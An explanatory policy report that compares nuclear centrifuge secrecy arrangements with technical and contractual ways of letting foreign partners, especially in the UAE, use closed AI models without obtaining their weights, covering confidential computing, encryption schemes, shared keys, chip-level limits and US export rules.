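Suppose a government buys a cluster, puts it in its own building and asks an AI developer to supply a model that government staff may use but not copy. Areva had a similar arrangement at Tricastin, where it owned the centrifuges but ETC kept their design secret from it. Chips on sale today can hide the weights from the cluster's administrators, usually reducing the cluster's output by a few per cent. They do not reliably protect the weights from an owner willing to attack the hardware. The government would also depend on the developer for a decryption key.

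The weights must be decrypted while the model runs, so ordinary encryption protects them only in storage and in transit. On a normal server, an administrator with full control can copy them from memory during that time. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the program in hardware-protected memory that the machine's owner should not be able to read.

### From the chip factory to the answer

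The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a design in which a developer sends an encrypted model to a customer's own machines. The customer can store and copy the encrypted file freely, because the file is useless without the key. At this stage the developer has to trust only its own staff, who hold the key and the original weights.

The protection starts in the factory, where NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software on the server can't read this key. The chip can sign statements with it, and a remote party can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, supplies similar evidence about itself. The developer and the partner must both trust these manufacturers, because anyone with a copy of the keys could forge the evidence used in the later steps.

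When the server starts, the hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the result, producing an attestation report. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint, but a correct fingerprint shows only which program is running, not that the program is safe. The developer therefore has to trust the hardware to measure correctly and the people who wrote the software to have made no serious mistakes. Some of that software may come from the party it is supposed to keep out. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), a post by Stanford's Hazy Research group, points out that users are safe from a cloud company only if they can inspect its virtual-machine software or bring their own.

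The developer then compares the report with a list of approved hardware and software versions. It can do this itself, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, warns that the check is difficult to build securely. If it uses NVIDIA's checking service instead, it must trust NVIDIA to check reports honestly as well as to make sound chips. Either way, it must trust whoever maintains the list of approved versions.

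If the report passes, the developer's key service releases the decryption key. The report includes a temporary public key that the protected program has just created, and the service encrypts the decryption key with it before sending it. The message crosses the partner's network, but only the protected program can decrypt it. The developer has to trust the administrators of the key service, who could release the key to the wrong machine. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

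The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering questions. The hardware encrypts data passing between the main processor and the AI chips, and from one AI chip to another. It also switches off the debugging tools that an administrator might use to look inside. Everyone has to trust the program, because it can read both the weights and the questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties inspect its source code, build it separately and check that their copies match the one on the server. The developer can let the other parties read the code because the program only loads and runs the model, and the secrets are in the encrypted file.

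Finally, the program encrypts the answer for the user who asked and returns it over the partner's network. The partner has to rely on its own applications not to store answers carelessly. Confidential computing does not prevent the partner from using the answers for distillation, so the developer has to trust the partner not to do so.

ETC designed the centrifuges at Georges Besse II and controlled how they were closed. An AI developer, by contrast, usually buys its protection from other companies, so a flaw in an Intel processor or an NVIDIA chip can expose a model even if the developer made no mistakes.

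### What the protection costs

The slowdown from confidential computing is usually too small to decide whether partners use it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025), from ETH Zurich, reports a slowdown of 4 to 8 per cent on NVIDIA's H100 chip, which shrank as the chip handled more requests at once and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests the newer B200 by running the same work on the same server with the protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor, and did not test whether the protection works. NVIDIA has published its own figures for the B300.

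| Work | Model | Hardware | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | One B200, adapted software | About 1%, 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering | Qwen3, 8 billion | One B200, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Four B200s | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Eight B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
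| Answering | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | B300 server | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Training | In-house model, 41 billion | Eight B200s | 13%, or 24% with 8-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | In-house model, 43 billion | Eight B200s | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |

NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance. The 14 throughput results it published for the B300 show an average loss of about 4 per cent.

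The calculations on the chip run at almost full speed, so most of the lost speed comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction from the main processor to a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In one test with a 9-billion-parameter model, standard software sent about 185 instructions per step, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Software that bundles the instructions and copies finished tokens in the background removes nearly all the loss on a single chip.

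Encrypted traffic between chips is harder to avoid. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14 per cent when its answers were 256 tokens long but only about 1 per cent at 2,048 tokens. The data exchange with the most overhead happens while the model reads the question, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. A service that gives mostly short replies would therefore lose more than the table shows.

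In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, the protection covers up to eight linked chips. NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin racks extend it to 72. Eight chips are enough to run a very large model. Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight have about 1,464 gigabytes. That would fit the one-terabyte model from the earlier example, with room for users' conversations. A partner could fill its cluster with separate copies of the model, each in its own protected server.

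Training is less suitable because a large run uses many servers at once. On the B200 system, the protection blocks the direct network connection that chips in different servers normally use, so data has to go through the main processors instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how this affects performance. They expect a new hardware standard to remove the need for this extra step, but their system did not yet support it. For that generation of chips, a large training run would probably lose at least the 11 to 24 per cent measured inside one server.

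### When the owner has the building

Security research published since 2025 has found that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the dangers its design does not cover, including physical attacks, side channels (unintended signals such as timing), faulty code inside the protected memory and dishonest administrators of the key service.

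A developer that rents servers from a large cloud company may accept this, because the company would lose a lot of business if its staff stole a model. But a partner government controls who enters its building and can keep a server for as long as it likes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends confidential computing at its two highest security levels, but only with protection against physical attack. By NVIDIA's description, its chips do not provide that protection on a partner's premises.

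A partner that got past the protection even once could run the model on other machines without a key, and the developer might never find out. Confidential computing is therefore most useful when the partner intends to keep its promise but can't vouch for every technician. It offers much less protection against a government that has decided to take the weights.

### Computing without trusting the chip

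Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. The numbers stay encrypted throughout, so nobody has to trust the chip.

The method is still far too slow for a large model. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) tested a model with 8 billion parameters on one H100, using an input of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. An earlier method took 1,652 seconds to process the input. The new one was 4.51 times as fast but still took about six minutes, and the model has less than a hundredth of the parameters in the one-terabyte example. Adding chips does not always help. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system ran more slowly on eight workstation chips than on four because the connections between them were too slow.

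Most of a language model's computing normally goes into multiplying large tables of numbers, but under encryption these multiplications take comparatively few resources. The smaller non-linear steps between them, such as turning scores into probabilities, take most of the resources, according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026).

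This kind of system also usually hides the question from the server but not the weights. A partner could use it to send secret questions to a developer that kept the model on its own machines. To hide the weights on the partner's machines, the developer would have to encrypt them too, which would make the calculation even slower.

Splitting the computation can protect both sides' secrets. The developer and its partner each hold random-looking pieces of the data, calculate on their own pieces and exchange messages, and neither can reconstruct what the other put in. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that the first system tested on a 7-billion-parameter model took about five minutes per token with three parties. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours. The system was designed to protect against parties who tried to learn from the messages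 they received, but only if they followed the procedure.

Newer systems have improved on this, but the review still finds them orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing. Adding more parties slows them further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two to five parties raised the response time of very small models from under a second to several seconds, even without network delays. The developer's machines would also have to take part in every answer, so the partner could not run the model on its cluster alone.

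### Guards instead of encryption

The arrangement closest to ETC's practice is to have the developer's own staff run and guard the machines. NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal provides part of this. It launched on 21 October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (界面新闻, 2026). The developer takes over whole servers on somebody else's premises, runs the software and checks the hardware itself. This keeps the owner's software away from the model, but the owner still has physical access to the machines unless the developer also controls the room.

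Guards can make up for the chips' weakness against physical attack without slowing the model. But a developer would need them for much longer than ETC, which had to control only the assembly building. Weights are in a server's memory whenever the model runs, so the developer would have to guard the server room day and night for as long as the model was valuable. Staffing one post takes 168 hours a week, or almost five people working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. That is a minor expense for a cluster worth billions, but may be too expensive for small clusters in thirty countries.

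The host government could also order the guards to leave, as Iran could have expelled the foreign staff in Forden and Thomson's plan. The developer has an advantage over a centrifuge supplier because, if the guards can switch off the servers before they go, the readable weights should disappear from memory, leaving only the encrypted file.

### Hiding the partner's questions from the developer

The same protected memory can hide a partner's questions from the developer. In NVIDIA's design, the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers, and the partner decides which records to keep. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a hosted service meant to hide a user's questions and answers from everyone else, including Cohere, the AI developer that runs it.

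Some customers care enough about keeping their data private to give up a model. Since a policy change in June 2026, Anthropic can keep customers' data from its Fable model, though it says it does so only to check for misuse. A large American utility then cancelled a test of Fable because Anthropic would not commit permanently to keeping none of its data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. The aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open models on its own servers, which have no outside connection.

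The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that one protected environment can guard both the users' questions and the developer's weights. The hardware can do that, but the developer and the partner may want different software. If the developer can't read the questions, it can't check them for signs of distillation or cyberattack planning. NVIDIA's design does not protect the partner from a malicious program supplied by the developer, so the partner would need its own experts to inspect the code.

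The two sides could agree to run an automatic misuse check inside the protected memory and have it report only the number of suspicious requests. Both could inspect the check's code and use attestation to confirm that nobody had replaced it. But the developer could no longer settle a doubtful case by reading the conversation, and the partner would have to accept a foreign company's monitor on its machines.

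### Who can switch the model off?

In this design, the developer controls the decryption keys, as NVIDIA states, so it decides whether the partner can load the model again. It may have less power over a model already running, because the attestation check usually happens once, at start-up. A server that has received the key can keep running the model until someone restarts it, unless the developer's program requires regular renewal. The partner can stop the model at any time by unplugging the servers.

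A developer would therefore have more power over its partner than ETC has over Orano, whose centrifuges would keep running without ETC's permission. The partner's position would be closer to that of a foreign shareholder at Angarsk, even though the machines would be in its own building. The partner would also find it harder to prepare for a cut-off, because it couldn't store answers to future questions the way a utility stores enriched uranium.

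The partner would still have working chips, though, and could load an open model. Going by estimates of the gap between open and closed models, that model would be some months behind the closed one. Hospitals and ministries would also have to retest their applications before relying on the replacement.

A developer might withhold the key because of an unpaid bill, a newly discovered security flaw or an order from its own government. A contract could require notice and an explanation in the first two cases, but it would give the partner little protection against a government order, because the developer has to obey its home country's law.

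### Keys held by several states

States that do not want to depend on one developer could hold the key jointly. Secret sharing, a standard method, splits a key into pieces so that a chosen number of holders can combine theirs to restore it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

A developer can split a key among three holders so that any two of them can restore it. If the key is 7, the developer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives the holders the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19), one each. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much longer keys, and they use curves instead of lines when more than two holders must combine their points.

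The number of holders who must agree also determines how many can stop the model. If *k* of *n* holders must release their pieces, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block the release by refusing. With five states and a threshold of three, three states must refuse to cut off a partner. With a threshold of five, one state can do it alone, much as one government can block a decision of the Quadripartite Committee.

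The developer has good reason to object to a threshold of three, because any three states that can restore the key without the developer can also decrypt the file and keep the weights. The states could agree to send their pieces only into protected memory, each after checking the attestation report, so that no person ever saw the whole key. But three of them could still combine their pieces in secret. Hardware could lock the pieces away from their holders, but each holder would have physical access to that hardware and could try to extract the piece.

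The developer could insist on holding a piece of the key that every release requires, which would restore its veto. Joint keys are therefore easier to imagine for a model that several states have paid for and trained together, because each of them already has a claim to the weights.

### Rules built into the chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would limit what a chip may do as well as who may read its memory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British government research funder ARIA, sets out the idea. A sealed, tamper-proof box would contain the AI chip and a small processor that monitored its instructions and data. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), this processor could limit the amount of computing or the size of a data set, and prove to others, without revealing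 the work itself, that the chip had kept to those limits.

Partners in a shared cluster could agree, for example, that its chips may run an approved model but not train another above a certain size. This would make it harder for a partner with access to the model's answers and machine time to train a rival model. A built-in limit is at least possible for AI because a chip can count its own operations, whereas a centrifuge cannot limit its own enrichment.

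The most obvious objection is that flexHEGs are still a concept, while partners are buying chips now. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers adding the controls to existing hardware as well as building them into new chips. Either way, somebody would have to persuade manufacturers and owners to accept equipment whose main purpose is to block some of their instructions.

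A supervisor would also be better at measuring work than at judging its purpose. Two training runs of the same size might produce a medical model and a tool for cyberattacks, and a limit on computing would apply equally to both. The 20 per cent limit in the side letter to the Treaty of Cardiff has the same weakness.

The owner would still have the box in its building. The sealed enclosure is meant to provide the physical protection that today's chips lack, but nobody has shown that one could withstand a state with years to work on it and plenty of spare chips for practice. Inspectors could reduce the risk by counting the boxes and checking them for damage, but they would need regular access, which the host could refuse.

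The partners would also have to decide who may change the rules. If one government can approve an update alone, it controls every partner's chips. Requiring several signatures would prevent that, but a disagreement could leave outdated rules in force. Joint control of the rules is less dangerous for the developer than joint control of a decryption key, because conspiring to change a limit on computing would not give governments the weights.

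*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends working on simpler controls at the same time, including offline licensing. An offline licence lets a chip run for a set amount of use without staying connected to the issuer, after which the chip needs a new signed licence. A licence lasting about six months would keep the partner's model running through a network failure or a sudden political quarrel. The developer could still end the arrangement by refusing to renew, and the partner would have until the licence ran out to prepare a replacement.

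## Do existing AI compute agreements give use without know-how?

American companies already run closed AI models in the United Arab Emirates, in data centres that an Emirati group built for them. The Emirati side gets answers from the models, and at the largest planned site it probably also owns the chips. The published terms of these projects neither give an Emirati partner a copy of a leading model's weights nor clearly rule it out. The US government wrote an export rule to control weights but does not enforce it.

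### Microsoft's data centres in the UAE

The Emirati group is G42, whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with G42, along with a binding security agreement that the companies had drafted in consultation with the US and UAE governments (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

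A month later Smith said a second phase could include exporting model weights, according to Asia Financial. The companies had not yet worked out how to protect them. Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024) added that the two governments had no direct agreement on transferring sensitive technology. Areva and Urenco, by contrast, could not complete their deal until four governments had settled the secrecy rules in a treaty.

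The companies' data centres in the UAE so far resemble Urenco's plant at Eunice, where the technology holder's group runs the machines on foreign soil. According to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, G42 and its data-centre company Khazna were building three sites for Microsoft, of 30, 30 and 100 megawatts. In November 2025 Microsoft reported that it had brought in chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s and had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. It used the imported chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as open models. Running a model requires its weights, so copies of some closed models are apparently already in the UAE, on machines that Microsoft operates.

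According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the US export licence for one Microsoft site required Microsoft to keep out anyone from a country under a US arms embargo, including people who work for organisations based in China. It also barred anyone from those countries from using the site to train models. These conditions protect the site from China rather than from G42.

The reported restrictions on G42 concern what it does with the technology. It may not use Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and it needs Microsoft's permission to share them with other governments or militaries. Microsoft says the security agreement also covers technology transfer, physical security and checks on customers. The companies do not appear to have published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has a rule like the Treaty of Cardiff's that shareholders gain no access to secrets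 through their shares.

Four researchers toured a 21-megawatt site in late 2024 for the CSIS study. The security looked normal for a commercial data centre, but they doubted it would be enough against a state. They had the same doubt about data centres in the United States, though those are not on a partner's territory. They could not verify all of G42's claims. The UAE government paid travel costs for some of the delegation but did not fund the research.

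Microsoft also deliberately shares some know-how. It has almost 1,000 staff in the UAE, nearly 100 of them engineers, and a laboratory in Abu Dhabi that specialises in large models and in adjusting them after their main training. The laboratory has helped researchers train language models for languages spoken in Kenya, Malawi and other African countries. The methods shared in this work are probably not the ones behind a leading closed model.

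Microsoft executives told the CSIS researchers that they could "lock" the UAE into American technology because moving to another cloud is expensive. The researchers were sceptical, since companies with enough engineers already use several clouds. G42 wants its software to run on several makes of chip and buys from Cerebras and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia. This gives it more suppliers than Orano, which can get centrifuges only from ETC. However, all three chip makers need the US government's permission to supply G42.

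### Stargate UAE

The second arrangement is much larger. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, planned with G42, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco and SoftBank. It is the first project of OpenAI for Countries, a programme that aimed for ten national partnerships in its initial phase. According to Verdict, G42 is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, Epoch AI considers G42 the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI their user.

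If that is right, the partner in Stargate UAE pays for and owns the machines, as at Tricastin, and the technology holder runs them, as at Eunice. G42's staff would then have no operational reason to handle the weights. But G42 would own the machines and would have constructed the building that houses them, and current chips do not reliably protect weights from an owner willing to attack the hardware.

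OpenAI promised the UAE nationwide access to ChatGPT and help using its tools in government, energy, healthcare, education and transport. The UAE promised to invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States. OpenAI's announcement does not mention model weights.

In August 2026 a Khazna executive said workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment. He or she said the company would hand over capacity before the end of the year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). On 18 November Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction with no working capacity, although its latest satellite image was a year old. Epoch AI expected 200 megawatts by December and the full gigawatt around January 2028, at a total cost of about $38 billion.

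Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE during the regional conflict, damaging the buildings and disrupting their power. An outside attacker can therefore cut off the developer and the partner at the same time, whatever they have agreed.

Some partners get only the use of a model. On 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC agreed with G42 and OpenAI to use OpenAI's Frontier platform to coordinate production and sales, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ADNOC also has its own system, built with the Emirati company AIQ around a language model with 70 billion parameters and drawing on more than 50 years of company data. If OpenAI ended the service, ADNOC could fall back on this system, though it would probably be weaker.

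### G42's own machines and models

G42 also runs clusters for itself and its customers. The main American worry there is who uses the chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the Common Operating Picture, a system G42 is piloting that cryptographically tracks every job on a cluster and lets US partners check in real time that only authorised parties are using the cluster. A US State Department official called the scheme voluntary and welcomed it. Neither government appears to have published an independent test.

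Such a system could catch a banned Chinese company renting chips under its own name. It would be less useful against an approved customer who trained a rival model on another model's answers, unless it also recorded what each job was for.

G42 has also reversed the usual roles, supplying the model while the American side supplied the computing time. Axios reported in 2024 that G42 was training Jais, its Arabic and English language model, on Cerebras machines at data centres in the United States. Emirati technology and business people told the CSIS researchers that local models performed poorly compared with American ones. But Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, said the country was using American technology while building its own platforms, "something that we control, we own". An American developer has to expect a partner with this aim to try to learn from what it uses.

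In the table below, "presumably" marks an inference from who develops or runs the model.

| Question | Microsoft's UAE data centres | Stargate UAE | G42's own clusters | Jais training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines? | Microsoft | Probably G42 | G42 | G42 or Cerebras |
| Where are they? | UAE | UAE | UAE | United States |
| Who holds the weights? | Presumably Microsoft and the developers | Presumably OpenAI | Whoever brings the model | Presumably G42 |
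| What does the partner receive? | Answers, cloud services, staff training | Access to ChatGPT and other tools | Machine time to use or sell | Machine time for its own model |
| Who can cut it off? | Microsoft, the developers, the UAE as host | OpenAI and Oracle, the UAE as host | G42; the US can refuse more chips | Cerebras, the US as host |
| Who may inspect? | Contractors of the US Defense Department, reportedly | Not announced | US partners, in a pilot | Not announced |

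### The export rule on weights that nobody enforces

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* also lists a new control on model weights that the rule created. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says this control applied to certain closed models.

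Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the bureau announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Greenberg Traurig points out that this announcement did not formally rescind the rule, and Holland & Knight (2026) noted that no replacement had appeared by 5 June 2026. The control on weights therefore remained formally in place but unenforced, and another law firm, Pillsbury, described companies as having to judge the risk themselves. A developer planning to put weights in a foreign data centre has to consider that a later administration might decide to enforce the control.

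The Bureau of Industry and Security does enforce controls on chips, but only for some destinations. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to certain groups of countries. It also needs one to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company receives the chips elsewhere (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). In January 2026 the bureau loosened its policy towards China for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

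*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out rules specific to the UAE. Since July 2026, Emirati government agencies can receive advanced chips without a licence, as can eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The rules do not cover state-owned companies, so ADNOC would need separate approval to receive such chips itself, although it can use models that run on another organisation's chips.

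G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same permission only until 6 April 2027. They can keep it by becoming American companies before then, and otherwise have to apply again. The rule does not specify what becoming American would involve. The Treaty of Cardiff let French engineers see some secrets because France had joined the treaty, whereas here the US government is inviting the partner company itself to become American.

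The July rule does not mention model weights. For centrifuges, the governments wrote detailed rules on who could see the design and left deliveries of closed machines largely to the companies. The United States has done nearly the reverse with AI, regulating the machines and leaving the weights to the companies that hold them. This makes some sense because a thief without enough chips can make little use of a stolen model. The argument is much weaker for a partner that already owns a large cluster, since G42, for example, would have the chips to run a model it copied at Stargate UAE.

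### Rationing what the model will do

A developer can also let a partner use a model while withholding some of its capabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave only a small group of testers the model's full capabilities in cyberattack and defence, according to *Path to Astra*. Other customers could still use Astra for their ordinary work.

The 20 per cent enrichment limit at Georges Besse II depends on inspectors. By contrast, a developer that runs the AI model can enforce its own limit on each answer, and can lift it for one user but not others.

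Limits on what a model will do are harder to enforce when it runs on a partner's machines. If the limit depends on a filter around the model, someone who obtains the weights can run it without the filter. Confidential computing could show the developer that the filter was in place at start-up, as long as the hardware protection held. For the most dangerous abilities, a developer would be safer keeping the model on its own machines and sending partners only the answers.

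A partner government may resent such limits, especially if it wants the cyber capabilities to defend its own networks. It also cannot easily tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's real ability or a restriction on customers like itself. While a uranium buyer can measure the uranium-235 concentration in a cylinder, an AI customer would have to rely on the developer's word or on someone with fuller access.

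The United States could instead keep its newest chips to itself for a time before exporting them. One G42 executive told the CSIS researchers that he would accept such a delay, for example of six months. A partner would then always have the previous generation, much as China received older centrifuges from Russia.

### Who may look inside?

According to reports, contractors for the US Defense Department inspect the Microsoft sites in the UAE for security gaps, and G42's tracking system is meant to show who uses its chips. The Emirati government could not learn from either whether a model is safe or does what its developer claims. No published term gives Emirati officials the right to examine a closed model in their own country.

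Outside evaluators could fill part of this gap. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

An evaluator who had tested a model could tell a partner what the model can do without sharing its weights or training methods. The NRC plays a comparable role at Eunice, but the plant must give it access to operate legally. The two AI companies made voluntary promises, which they could presumably narrow later.

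To judge how a model might misbehave, the evaluators may also need to learn its developer's secret training methods, which they could take to their next employer. The developer would want clearance and secrecy rules for them, and the partner would want some assurance that those rules would not stop them from reporting problems. The partner would also need to know that the version on its cluster was the one the evaluators had tested.

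A government that owned part of a cluster might ask to appoint an evaluator. The developer could object that this person would answer to the government, which the black box was meant to keep out. An evaluator acceptable to both would be easier to agree on, but neither company seems to have made its promise with foreign partners in mind.

### What joint projects would share

In the UAE, an American company brings a finished model. Some researchers have instead proposed that governments develop advanced AI together, which would give each member a stronger claim to the result. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international facility with a monopoly on the most advanced systems. Members would share the benefits, but membership alone would not let them see the research.

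The paper does not discuss model weights separately, but its rules on research are so strict that members probably wouldn't get the weights. Staff would vet findings before sharing them with other researchers, "including those from signatory countries". The paper's reason is that a method for making small models safer and more capable might also make the largest ones much more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that states would have reason to join even without this access, because they would gain economically and face less danger from uncontrolled AI.

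The facility would begin with narrow systems for science and medicine, and members would receive verified results, such as a new treatment, rather than answers from a general model. Sharing these results with one more country would cost almost nothing. This would be more restrictive than Angarsk, whose members could at least order the plant's main product. If the facility later produced general systems that it judged safe, member states might deploy them, but the paper does not say whether they would receive copies, which would end the black-box arrangement, or only remote access.

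*Taking control* (2023), which makes the same proposal, calls for closed buildings, security clearances and an isolated network. A member could hardly query a model on an isolated network from its own ministries, so it would have to send staff to the site or wait for someone to carry results out. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a possible exception, a separate pool of computing power that members could use remotely while the consortium monitored their use.

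Hausenloy and colleagues also propose secrecy rules for staff. Scientists would work in separate compartments, sign non-disclosure agreements backed by prison sentences, and accept limits on similar work after they left. These rules would make it harder for departing staff to take methods with them, but the compartments would also slow the work, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising research could make it less inventive.

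CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the paper's example of countries concentrating equipment that none of them could easily copy. The proposed consortium would also have a single site, but it would be more secretive than CERN, which has released experimental data to the public. Physicists from CERN's member countries would expect to learn how an experiment worked, whereas the consortium's members would have to pay for research that their own scientists might never see.

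The proposal tries to stop members from building rivals by banning large training runs everywhere else, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations. That would not stop distillation into an existing smaller model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of answers takes:

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations

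This is less than a thousandth of the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the limit to fall as training became more efficient, but a limit low enough to cover a run of this size would also cover a lot of ordinary research. If members could put large numbers of questions to the consortium's best model, the ban on training would do little to protect the model's abilities, and the consortium would have to restrict the answers as well.
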